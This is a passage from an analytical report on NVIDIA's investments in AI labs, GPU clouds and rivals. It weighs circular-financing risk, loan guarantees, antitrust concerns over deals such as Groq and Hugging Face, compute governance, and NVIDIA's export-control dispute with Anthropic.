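| 25% | $1.2 billion | $0.9 billion | $9.1 billion |
| 50% | $2.4 billion | $1.8 billion | $8.2 billion |
| All | $4.8 billion | $3.6 billion | $6.4 billion |

In the top row, the critics are wrong about demand. NVIDIA has made an ordinary investment, and its revenue would be the same without it. In the bottom row, NVIDIA has in effect bought $10 billion of shares for $6.4 billion, which is an excellent deal if the developer succeeds. But $4.8 billion of its revenue would disappear as soon as it stopped investing. NVIDIA's sales are therefore least dependable when its investments increase them most.

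### How large the effect could be

NVIDIA's spending on shares in other companies can be compared with its revenue in the same period.

| Period | Revenue | Share purchases | Purchases as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $26.6 billion | 33% |
| May to July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $15.8 billion | 16% |
| August to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $15.7 billion | 14% |
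| Nine months together | $293.6 billion | $58.1 billion | 20% |
| Same nine months of 2025 | $147.8 billion | $4.95 billion | 3% |

The 20% figure overstates how much money NVIDIA recycled. Some of the investment went to suppliers, which do not buy its chips in quantity. In March 2026, NVIDIA put $2 billion each into Coherent and Lumentum, two makers of optical parts. Kress told analysts in November that suppliers might need "assistance in terms of capital" and that helping them was a very good use of NVIDIA's money. NVIDIA also sold $7.2 billion of shares in the six months to July, which the table does not subtract. Customers spend part of what they receive on salaries, power and other companies' chips. If all $58.1 billion had followed the path in the worked example, $27.9 billion would have returned to NVIDIA, or 9.5% of its revenue. Only the purchases that customers would not have made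 without the investment would have raised NVIDIA's sales.

However, the 20% figure understates NVIDIA's support for its customers because it excludes guarantees, promises to rent computing power, and borrowing. In the vehicle planned for xAI, loans would have let each dollar of equity pay for up to $2.67 of chips.

### CoreWeave and other GPU clouds

CoreWeave, a New Jersey company that once mined cryptocurrency, shows how these forms of support work together. NVIDIA invested $100 million in it in 2023, ordered $250 million of shares in its 2025 public offering and bought another $2 billion in January 2026. These sums are small compared with the $30 billion or more that CoreWeave planned to spend on equipment and buildings in 2026.

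CoreWeave borrows most of the money it spends on chips. It typically sets up a subsidiary to buy the chips for a particular customer contract and borrows against both the chips and the contract. The customer's payments repay the loan over several years. CoreWeave arranged $2.3 billion of such debt in 2023 and about $7.5 billion in 2024. Lenders rely mainly on the customer for repayment, often a large company such as Microsoft, and can seize the chips if the payments stop.

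The value of that security depends on how long old chips stay useful. NVIDIA told analysts in its 2025 memo that customers still ran its A100 chips, released in 2020, at high utilization. Burry argued that chips lose their economic value after two or three years. If he is right, the chips could be worth much less than the remaining debt when a borrower defaults.

In September 2025 NVIDIA agreed to buy any cloud capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others, through April 2032. CoreWeave valued the initial order at $6.3 billion. NVIDIA pays little while demand is strong. If demand fell, it would have to rent back chips it had sold to CoreWeave just as its sales of new ones were dropping. The agreement makes CoreWeave a safer borrower, which helps it buy more chips now.

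NVIDIA has backed several similar companies. In December 2024 it joined a $700 million share sale by Nebius, an Amsterdam company that grew out of the Russian internet group Yandex, and in March 2026 it agreed to invest $2 billion more. It also took part in a $305 million round for Together AI, which rents out NVIDIA chips and runs open models for developers.

NVIDIA is a large customer of these clouds. Kress said in November 2026 that its future commitments to them totaled $32 billion. In its April report, NVIDIA put all its cloud service commitments at $30 billion, due over six years or more, and said they were mainly for its own research. That is plausible, because about $6 billion of the total was due in the following nine months, equal to roughly 28% of NVIDIA's research and development spending at the pace of the July quarter. These are normal purchases if NVIDIA needs the computing,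 but they are another form of support if it rents more than it needs in order to keep its customers busy. NVIDIA can reduce or cancel some of the capacity, so it may spend less than the $32 billion.

### Guarantees and outside lenders

By October 2026 NVIDIA had guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, about a quarter of its annual revenue at the recent pace. Lucent's loans and guarantees in 2000 were roughly the same share of its revenue. Most of NVIDIA's total is the guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio site, which has not yet taken effect.

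The Ohio guarantee is narrower than Lucent's lending was. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) explains that NVIDIA owes nothing unless OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. The site's owner, SB Energy, must then try to find another tenant at the same price and, if it fails, try to sell. NVIDIA covers only the remaining shortfall, and OpenAI must pay it back, though that obligation would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent. Dina described the guarantee as covering the buildings' value rather than the rent, but NVIDIA says the guarantee also covers part of the rent.

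News of the deal had worried investors. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that NVIDIA was considering a much larger guarantee, together with $350 billion of chip financing. NVIDIA's shares fell about 4.5% during trading that day. The final deal was smaller, but it still made NVIDIA a guarantor of part of the tenant's obligations as well as its chip supplier and shareholder. NVIDIA also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in the landlord, whose existing investors include OpenAI and SoftBank (NVIDIA, 2026).

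NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* asks whether this is circular financing and answers, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." It adds that other customers could use the site if OpenAI left. This argument works if OpenAI fails for its own reasons while demand for computing stays strong, but it is much weaker if OpenAI fails because the whole market has shrunk, since other tenants would then be hard to find.

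NVIDIA's other guarantees, about $13 billion in total, have also grown quickly. In April it reported at most $3.5 billion of exposure from guaranteeing partners' facility leases. The partners had set aside $712 million to protect NVIDIA and had given it warrants in return for the guarantees, so it can profit if their shares rise.

NVIDIA is also trying to bring in money from outside investors. It belongs to the AI Infrastructure Partnership, which the asset manager BlackRock started in 2024 with Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX. The partnership aims to raise $30 billion of equity and up to $100 billion including debt, and in 2025 it joined a $40 billion agreement to buy Aligned Data Centers. In August 2026 NVIDIA announced a plan with BlackRock and five other financial firms, including Apollo and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion over time to finance computing. They had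 not yet signed definitive agreements.

### How many sales are additional

NVIDIA's explanation of the Ohio deal fits poorly with its claim that demand exceeds supply. The company says that frontier labs are growing faster than their credit can support, and that many cannot secure data centers on their own. If that is right, at least some of the Ohio sales depend on NVIDIA's help. Without it, OpenAI might have rented space elsewhere, but that would probably have taken longer, and OpenAI might have used other companies' chips.

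The guarantee could still be profitable for NVIDIA. The company expects $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue from each generation of chips at the site. At a 75% gross margin, the first generation alone would bring in $112 billion to $150 billion of gross profit. NVIDIA could therefore pay out the maximum $105 billion and still make a profit, provided that OpenAI had paid for the chips and would not otherwise have bought them for another site.

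The evidence from 2026 suggests that additional sales are a minority of NVIDIA's total sales. Its quarterly purchases of shares in other companies fell by about 40% between April and October, while its revenue rose by 42%. This is not conclusive, because orders may come some time after the investments that lead to them. Finished products made up only $9.2 billion of its $25.8 billion inventory in April, which does not suggest that unsold chips were accumulating. Its gross margin also stayed near 75%, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a supplier can support a customer without reducing its own margin by buying the customer's shares instead of cutting prices.

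Most sales also go to companies that do not need NVIDIA's money, such as the big cloud providers. But some of these providers buy chips to serve AI labs that do need it. In January 2026, Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion of contracted future revenue. NVIDIA's results do not show how much of its revenue indirectly depends on OpenAI.

### Whether end users can repay the buildout

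Circular financing matters much less if people and businesses eventually pay enough for AI to cover its costs. NVIDIA estimates that OpenAI's commitments, including an extension of the Ohio site, could be worth $600 billion in chips and related equipment through 2030, or more than $130 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, more than three times its 2024 revenue. To meet those commitments, it would need several more years of extraordinary growth or a great deal of outside money.

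Huang argued in August 2026 that AI's output had become "productive and profitable" and that several labs were now growing at the same time, whereas a year earlier one lab had driven the buildout. Growth at several labs does make NVIDIA less dependent on OpenAI.

Evidence from businesses was mixed at the start of the year. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by economists including Nicholas Bloom of Stanford, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% had seen no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three years. The firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. AI has improved a great deal since that survey, and firms may pay for it before they can measure a gain.

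### Who would bear the losses

NVIDIA's shareholders would lose more from a fall in chip sales than from a fall in the value of its investments. If NVIDIA's $109.7 billion of stakes lost half their value, the loss would be about $55 billion, less than its net income of $65.3 billion in the October quarter. A year-long 30% fall in data center sales would reduce its gross profit by about $97 billion. The Ohio guarantee could add to NVIDIA's losses after 2028.

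Lenders are taking on a growing share of the risk. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a paper by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, found that AI companies were moving from spending their own cash to borrowing, often from private credit funds. Lenders charged them about the same interest as other borrowers, even though stock prices implied that AI would transform the economy. The paper concluded that lenders might be underestimating the risks, or shareholders overestimating the profits. NVIDIA's plan to raise $500 billion from outside investors would shift more of the risk to lenders. The SEC's staff made such plans easier in July 2026 by deciding that firms packaging certain data center debts need not keep a share of the risk.

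Losses could also reach governments and the wider public. US officials say Japan is paying for the Ohio project's gas power under a trade deal, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). In January 2026, the International Monetary Fund estimated that a moderate fall in AI stocks, combined with tighter credit, would reduce global growth by about 0.4 percentage points.

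## Whether the stakes give NVIDIA power over labs, rivals and policy

Rebecca Haw Allensworth, who teaches antitrust law at Vanderbilt University, told Reuters in September 2025 that the planned OpenAI investment would give NVIDIA a reason to refuse to sell chips to OpenAI's competitors or to offer them worse terms. Another antitrust lawyer, Andre Barlow, warned that the investment could hold back rival chipmakers such as AMD. Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren, raised competition concerns in letters about the OpenAI deal and later about NVIDIA's deal with the chip designer Groq.

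NVIDIA responded publicly to questions about OpenAI by saying it would make every customer a top priority, "with or without any equity stake." It also backs many labs that compete with each other. Its defenders argue that this increases competition, because without such money only the largest technology companies could afford to train leading models.

Others think the shares matter little because labs depend on NVIDIA's chips anyway. *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French competition authority's 2024 study of generative AI warned of the industry's dependence on CUDA, the software developers use to program NVIDIA's chips. A lab with that dependence has to stay on good terms with NVIDIA whether or not NVIDIA owns shares in it.

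### How foreclosure would work

In competition law, foreclosure means using control of an input or a customer to shut rivals out. NVIDIA could withhold chips from labs it has no stake in. It could also use its stake in a lab to stop the lab from buying other companies' chips.

Suppose NVIDIA has 100,000 chips to sell and two labs want 70,000 each. It owns 4% of Lab A and none of Lab B. An even split would give each lab 50,000. If NVIDIA instead sells 70,000 to Lab A and 30,000 to Lab B, its sales stay the same. If the extra 20,000 chips make Lab A worth $1 billion more, NVIDIA's share of the gain is $40 million.

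Lab B may respond by placing its next order elsewhere. At $40,000 a chip and a 75% gross margin, an order for 20,000 chips brings NVIDIA $600 million of gross profit. A one-in-fifteen chance of losing that order would cancel out the $40 million. But if NVIDIA owned all of Lab A, it would gain the full $1 billion, and favoring Lab A would be profitable even if NVIDIA were certain to lose the order. Lab B's threat is weaker during a shortage, when NVIDIA can sell the same chips to someone else.

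NVIDIA's largest lab investments look much more like the 4% case, since even its full commitment to OpenAI buys only about 3.5% of the company. NVIDIA also owns shares in Anthropic, so helping either lab at the other's expense would hurt one of its own investments.

A minority stake can break the law. In 1957 the US Supreme Court ruled against du Pont, which owned 23% of General Motors and supplied it with paint and fabrics. The court found that the shares had helped du Pont win that business over other suppliers. NVIDIA's stakes in the leading labs are far smaller.

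### What part-owned labs buy

If NVIDIA's stakes kept rival chips out, OpenAI and Anthropic should be buying few of them. Both have announced very large orders.

| Lab | Chip supplier | Announced | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AMD | October 2025 | 6 gigawatts |
| OpenAI | Broadcom | October 2025 | 10 gigawatts |
| OpenAI | Cerebras | January 2026 | 0.75 gigawatts |
| OpenAI | Amazon | February 2026 | 2 gigawatts |
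| OpenAI | NVIDIA | February 2026 | 5 gigawatts |
| Anthropic | Google | October 2025 | more than 1 gigawatt, up to 1 million chips |
| Anthropic | NVIDIA, through Microsoft | November 2025 | 1 gigawatt at first |
| Anthropic | Google and Broadcom | April 2026 | about 3.5 gigawatts |
| Anthropic | Amazon | April 2026 | up to 5 gigawatts |

OpenAI has announced nearly 19 gigawatts of capacity with other chip suppliers. That is about twice its NVIDIA capacity, even if the 5 gigawatts in the table don't include the 4.25 at the Ohio site. OpenAI announced the AMD and Broadcom deals within three weeks of signing NVIDIA's $100 billion letter of intent. AMD also used equity to win the business, giving OpenAI warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares, which OpenAI earns partly by deploying AMD's chips.

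Some of these plans may shrink, as NVIDIA's own 10-gigawatt plan with OpenAI did. They still show that NVIDIA's money did not stop either lab from dealing with NVIDIA's competitors.

Anthropic's purchases offer some support for the general worry that investors gain power over the labs they own stakes in. Most of its announced computing capacity uses chips from Google and Amazon, which had invested billions of dollars in it before NVIDIA did. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. They found that the agreements required the labs to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services and gave the investors access to sensitive business information. NVIDIA has published no comparable terms.

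Smaller labs have less bargaining power than OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab have both announced large hardware deals with NVIDIA. These could reflect NVIDIA's influence as a shareholder, or the labs' preference for the hardware their engineers know best.

### Who gets scarce chips

NVIDIA does not publish how it divides its chips among customers, so nobody outside the company can check whether labs it partly owns get them sooner. The best-known accusation is about customers who consider rival chips, not about NVIDIA's stakes. Jonathan Ross, then Groq's chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal in early 2024 that chip buyers feared NVIDIA would delay their orders if it learned they were talking to a competitor. Ross had an interest in saying this because Groq competed with NVIDIA, and he now works for NVIDIA.

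Poolside, which builds AI models for writing software, is a better test of favoritism because NVIDIA had owned shares in it since 2024. In an August 2026 letter, Poolside reportedly told investors that to keep competing independently in open models, it would have needed more NVIDIA hardware than it could realistically get, according to The CODEW's *Startup Funding Watch* (2026). NVIDIA's stake had evidently not guaranteed Poolside enough chips. The shortage helped push Poolside into a deal with NVIDIA, which shows how much power a supplier of scarce chips can have over a lab.

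### License-and-hire deals

NVIDIA's deal with Poolside resembled Microsoft's earlier deal with Inflection. NVIDIA agreed to pay $6 billion for a license to Model Factory, Poolside's methods and software for building coding models, and to offer jobs to 109 employees. It also invested $1 billion, which would buy about 8% of the company at the reported valuation. The three founders stayed at Poolside, which can license the same technology to others. Poolside insisted in its letter that "this is not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire". It plans to pass the license fee on to its investors, so a small part may return to NVIDIA.

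The CODEW counted this as NVIDIA's third such deal. In September 2025 NVIDIA reportedly spent more than $900 million to license technology from Enfabrica and hire its chief executive and other staff. Enfabrica designs networking chips that connect large numbers of AI processors, and NVIDIA had been an investor since 2023.

The Groq deal, announced in December 2025, was much larger and involved a more direct competitor. Groq designs chips for inference, which means running trained models. Most reports put the price at $20 billion, although *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) put it at $17 billion. Either figure is more than twice Groq's $6.9 billion valuation three months earlier. NVIDIA took a non-exclusive license and hired Ross and other executives.

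US law requires companies to notify the government before large purchases of voting shares or assets, and officials can sue to block the deal. A non-exclusive license generally falls outside this rule because the owner keeps the technology and can license it again. Hiring people does not require notice either. NVIDIA had reason to want a quicker kind of deal, since it abandoned its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after the FTC sued to block it.

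The US Justice Department is examining whether NVIDIA structured its Groq deal to avoid review, according to *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026). The department opened the inquiry soon after the deal was announced and has sent NVIDIA a formal request for information. It could seek fines but is unlikely to force NVIDIA to undo the deal. To win, it would have to show that the license and the hiring together worked as a merger.

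NVIDIA called the deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed", one that rewards entrepreneurs and benefits consumers. Stanciuc noted that this defends the outcome but doesn't address why NVIDIA chose the structure. There is some evidence that customers benefit. By August 2026, NVIDIA had an inference system called Groq 3 LPX in full production, and Groq might have struggled to build it at that scale alone. But Groq has lost its founder and several other executives, so customers probably have one fewer serious alternative to NVIDIA.

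### d-Matrix and Intel

In October 2026 The Information reported that NVIDIA planned to buy a stake in d-Matrix, another inference chip designer. The stake's size is not public. The $5 billion in some headlines is the valuation under discussion for the whole company, up from $2 billion a year earlier, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia Is Funding the Chip Startup Built to Beat It* (2026).

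Three weeks before the report, d-Matrix had agreed to design its next chip, Raptor, to fit into NVIDIA's server racks. The chip will use NVLink Fusion, a version of NVIDIA's chip-to-chip connection that other chipmakers can build into their products. The agreement saves d-Matrix years of work on networking and rack design, and it lets NVIDIA sell the processors, networking equipment and rack around a chip that competes with its own.

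Qualcomm and Intel have also joined NVLink Fusion, and Amazon is designing its Trainium4 chip to work with it. NVIDIA owns no notable stake in Amazon, so it evidently does not need shares to draw competitors into its system. A stake in d-Matrix would mainly let NVIDIA profit if d-Matrix's Raptor chip succeeds. Raptor is due in late 2027, and its sales will depend partly on how well NVIDIA supports it.

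NVIDIA's $5 billion investment in Intel went through US merger review, and the FTC cleared it in December 2025. The companies had announced the deal in September, shortly after the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel. They also agreed that Intel would build central processors that connect to NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA paid $23.28 a share for about 4% of the company, and Fortune put the value of its Intel shares at $30 billion in June 2026. Intel sells few AI chips, so the deal removed little competition in that market, but it may have strengthened Intel against AMD in central processors.

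### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share open AI models and data. In August 2023 it raised $235 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion from investors including NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Qualcomm, Google and Amazon. With so many chipmakers among the shareholders, none of them had control. NVIDIA would gain control by buying the whole company, a purchase it announced on September 3, 2026, and expects to close in the first half of 2027.

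NVIDIA is paying $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, about 86 times its revenue, according to *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026). That implies yearly revenue of around $150 million, so NVIDIA must expect much faster growth or value the platform for other reasons. More than 18 million people use the platform to share over 3 million models. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that it would keep supporting every model builder, cloud and type of chip, and that "NVIDIA compute will not be required".

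This promise rules out the crudest form of foreclosure but not subtler ones, such as making new models run well on NVIDIA's chips first or giving NVIDIA's own models the best places on the site. An owner might also see early which models and chips developers are turning to.

Justice Department officials are asking whether buying Hugging Face would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Stan also reported that NVIDIA was in talks with Reflection AI about a takeover or a larger investment. Full ownership of a lab would strengthen NVIDIA's incentive to favor it, as in the example of Lab A.

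### Antitrust inquiries

| Authority | Chip sales | Investments and acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | whether NVIDIA put pressure on buyers | stakes in other companies, the Groq deal and Hugging Face |
| European Commission | questions to customers in 2024, no formal case known | cleared the purchase of Run:ai in 2024 |
| French competition authority | investigation near its end in July 2026 | concern about investments in GPU clouds in a 2024 study |
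| China's market regulator | preliminary finding against NVIDIA in September 2025 | the same case, which involves conditions on a past acquisition |

The Justice Department is the only one of the four known to be investigating NVIDIA's minority stakes. Its broad inquiry began under President Joe Biden. In November 2026, two US officials told Semafor that NVIDIA faced a competition investigation, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nvidia dreigt met onderzoeken van Amerikaanse justitie* (2026). It is unclear whether they meant a new case or the existing one.

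The European Commission asked in 2024 whether NVIDIA was tying sales of its chips to sales of its networking equipment. That year it unconditionally approved NVIDIA's purchase of Run:ai, whose software divides work among chips.

French investigators raided NVIDIA's local offices in September 2023, and the case at France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, was still open in late October 2026. The authority's 2024 study raised concerns about NVIDIA's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave, but its investigation appears to be about NVIDIA's conduct in the chip market. On December 4, 2026, the authority co-hosted a summit of G7 competition authorities on the main inputs into AI, as announced in its *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

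China's case concerns NVIDIA's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking equipment maker. China approved the purchase on condition that NVIDIA keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In 2025 the regulator found that NVIDIA had broken the conditions and said it would investigate further. US export controls complicate the dispute because they forbid some sales that China wants.

In August 2026 NVIDIA reportedly stopped offering AI clouds financing in return for a share of their revenue, less than two months after it had started. The Datatech Times' *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals over antitrust fears* (2026) attributed the halt to competition concerns. NVIDIA announced the Hugging Face purchase less than a week later, so these concerns have not made it cautious about every deal.

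### NVIDIA as a point of control

Compute governance is policy that steers AI development by controlling or monitoring computing hardware. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made the case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Data and algorithms are hard to control because people can easily copy them. Chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, and training a leading model requires large numbers of them.

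Very few companies can produce such chips. NVIDIA designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines that TSMC uses. Governments could regulate these companies to find out who is building large computing clusters, influence who gets chips, and cut off developers who break the rules. Sastry and colleagues also warned that governments could abuse this power, and that it would weaken if developers learned to build dangerous systems with less computing.

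NVIDIA's shares in AI labs could make it slightly more useful to a government monitoring those labs. A large shareholder may learn about a lab's finances and plans, which would help a government that could require NVIDIA to report them. But chip orders probably reveal more, and NVIDIA has those without owning shares.

NVIDIA's shares make it harder for governments to enforce rules on AI labs through the company. If a government told NVIDIA to stop supplying OpenAI, it would lose sales, as any chip seller would, but it would also lose money on its OpenAI shares. Once the Ohio guarantee takes effect, NVIDIA might also have to pay out if the cutoff led OpenAI to default. These added losses would give it a stronger reason to oppose the order or lobby against the rule behind it.

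An order to NVIDIA alone would also leave a lab free to use chips from Google or Amazon. TSMC makes most of those chips too, so it is a better place to apply a rule to the whole industry. TSMC has bought Anthropic shares, but it also has far less money in AI labs than NVIDIA does.

Governments may also be too close to NVIDIA to regulate it well. Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, amid a federal investigation of an alleged relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence operative. Less than two weeks later, President Donald Trump called into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return, and the board voted unanimously for it. Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* reports that the board said senior US officials had given it confidence that there was no national security risk. Officials who told Semafor about the Justice Department's inquiries knew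 of no sign that it wanted to prosecute Huang or NVIDIA. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reports that senior Democrats on two congressional committees had already begun investigating the administration's dealings with the company.

NVIDIA has other ways to build influence over AI policy. In October 2026 it donated computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, Butcher reported. The research groups, at University College London, Oxford and Imperial College London, gain computing that universities can rarely afford, but they may also become more reluctant to criticize NVIDIA.

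### The dispute with Anthropic over export controls

US export controls limit which AI chips NVIDIA can sell to China. NVIDIA has argued for looser rules and Anthropic for tighter ones, so their dispute helps test whether a supplier's stake in a lab brings their policy positions closer.

In April 2025, before NVIDIA invested, Anthropic called for stronger enforcement of chip export controls and described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters. NVIDIA dismissed these accounts as "tall tales". That June, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said about AI.

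In January 2026, two months after NVIDIA announced its investment in Anthropic, Amodei criticized the US government's decision to let NVIDIA sell its H200 chips to China, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He spoke out even though NVIDIA had promised Anthropic money and had not yet announced any payment. NVIDIA still bought Anthropic shares in February and November.

Anthropic is unusually hard for NVIDIA to influence because it has other chip suppliers and its founders hold most of the votes. A smaller lab that relied on NVIDIA for both chips and money might avoid criticizing it, and outsiders would probably never know.

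The stake gives NVIDIA little financial reason to change its own position. Its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no sales of data center computing chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If renewed access led to $10 billion of sales there, NVIDIA would make about $7.5 billion in gross profit at its usual margin. Anthropic's value would have to fall by more than $800 billion for NVIDIA to lose that much on the 0.91% of the company it bought in November.
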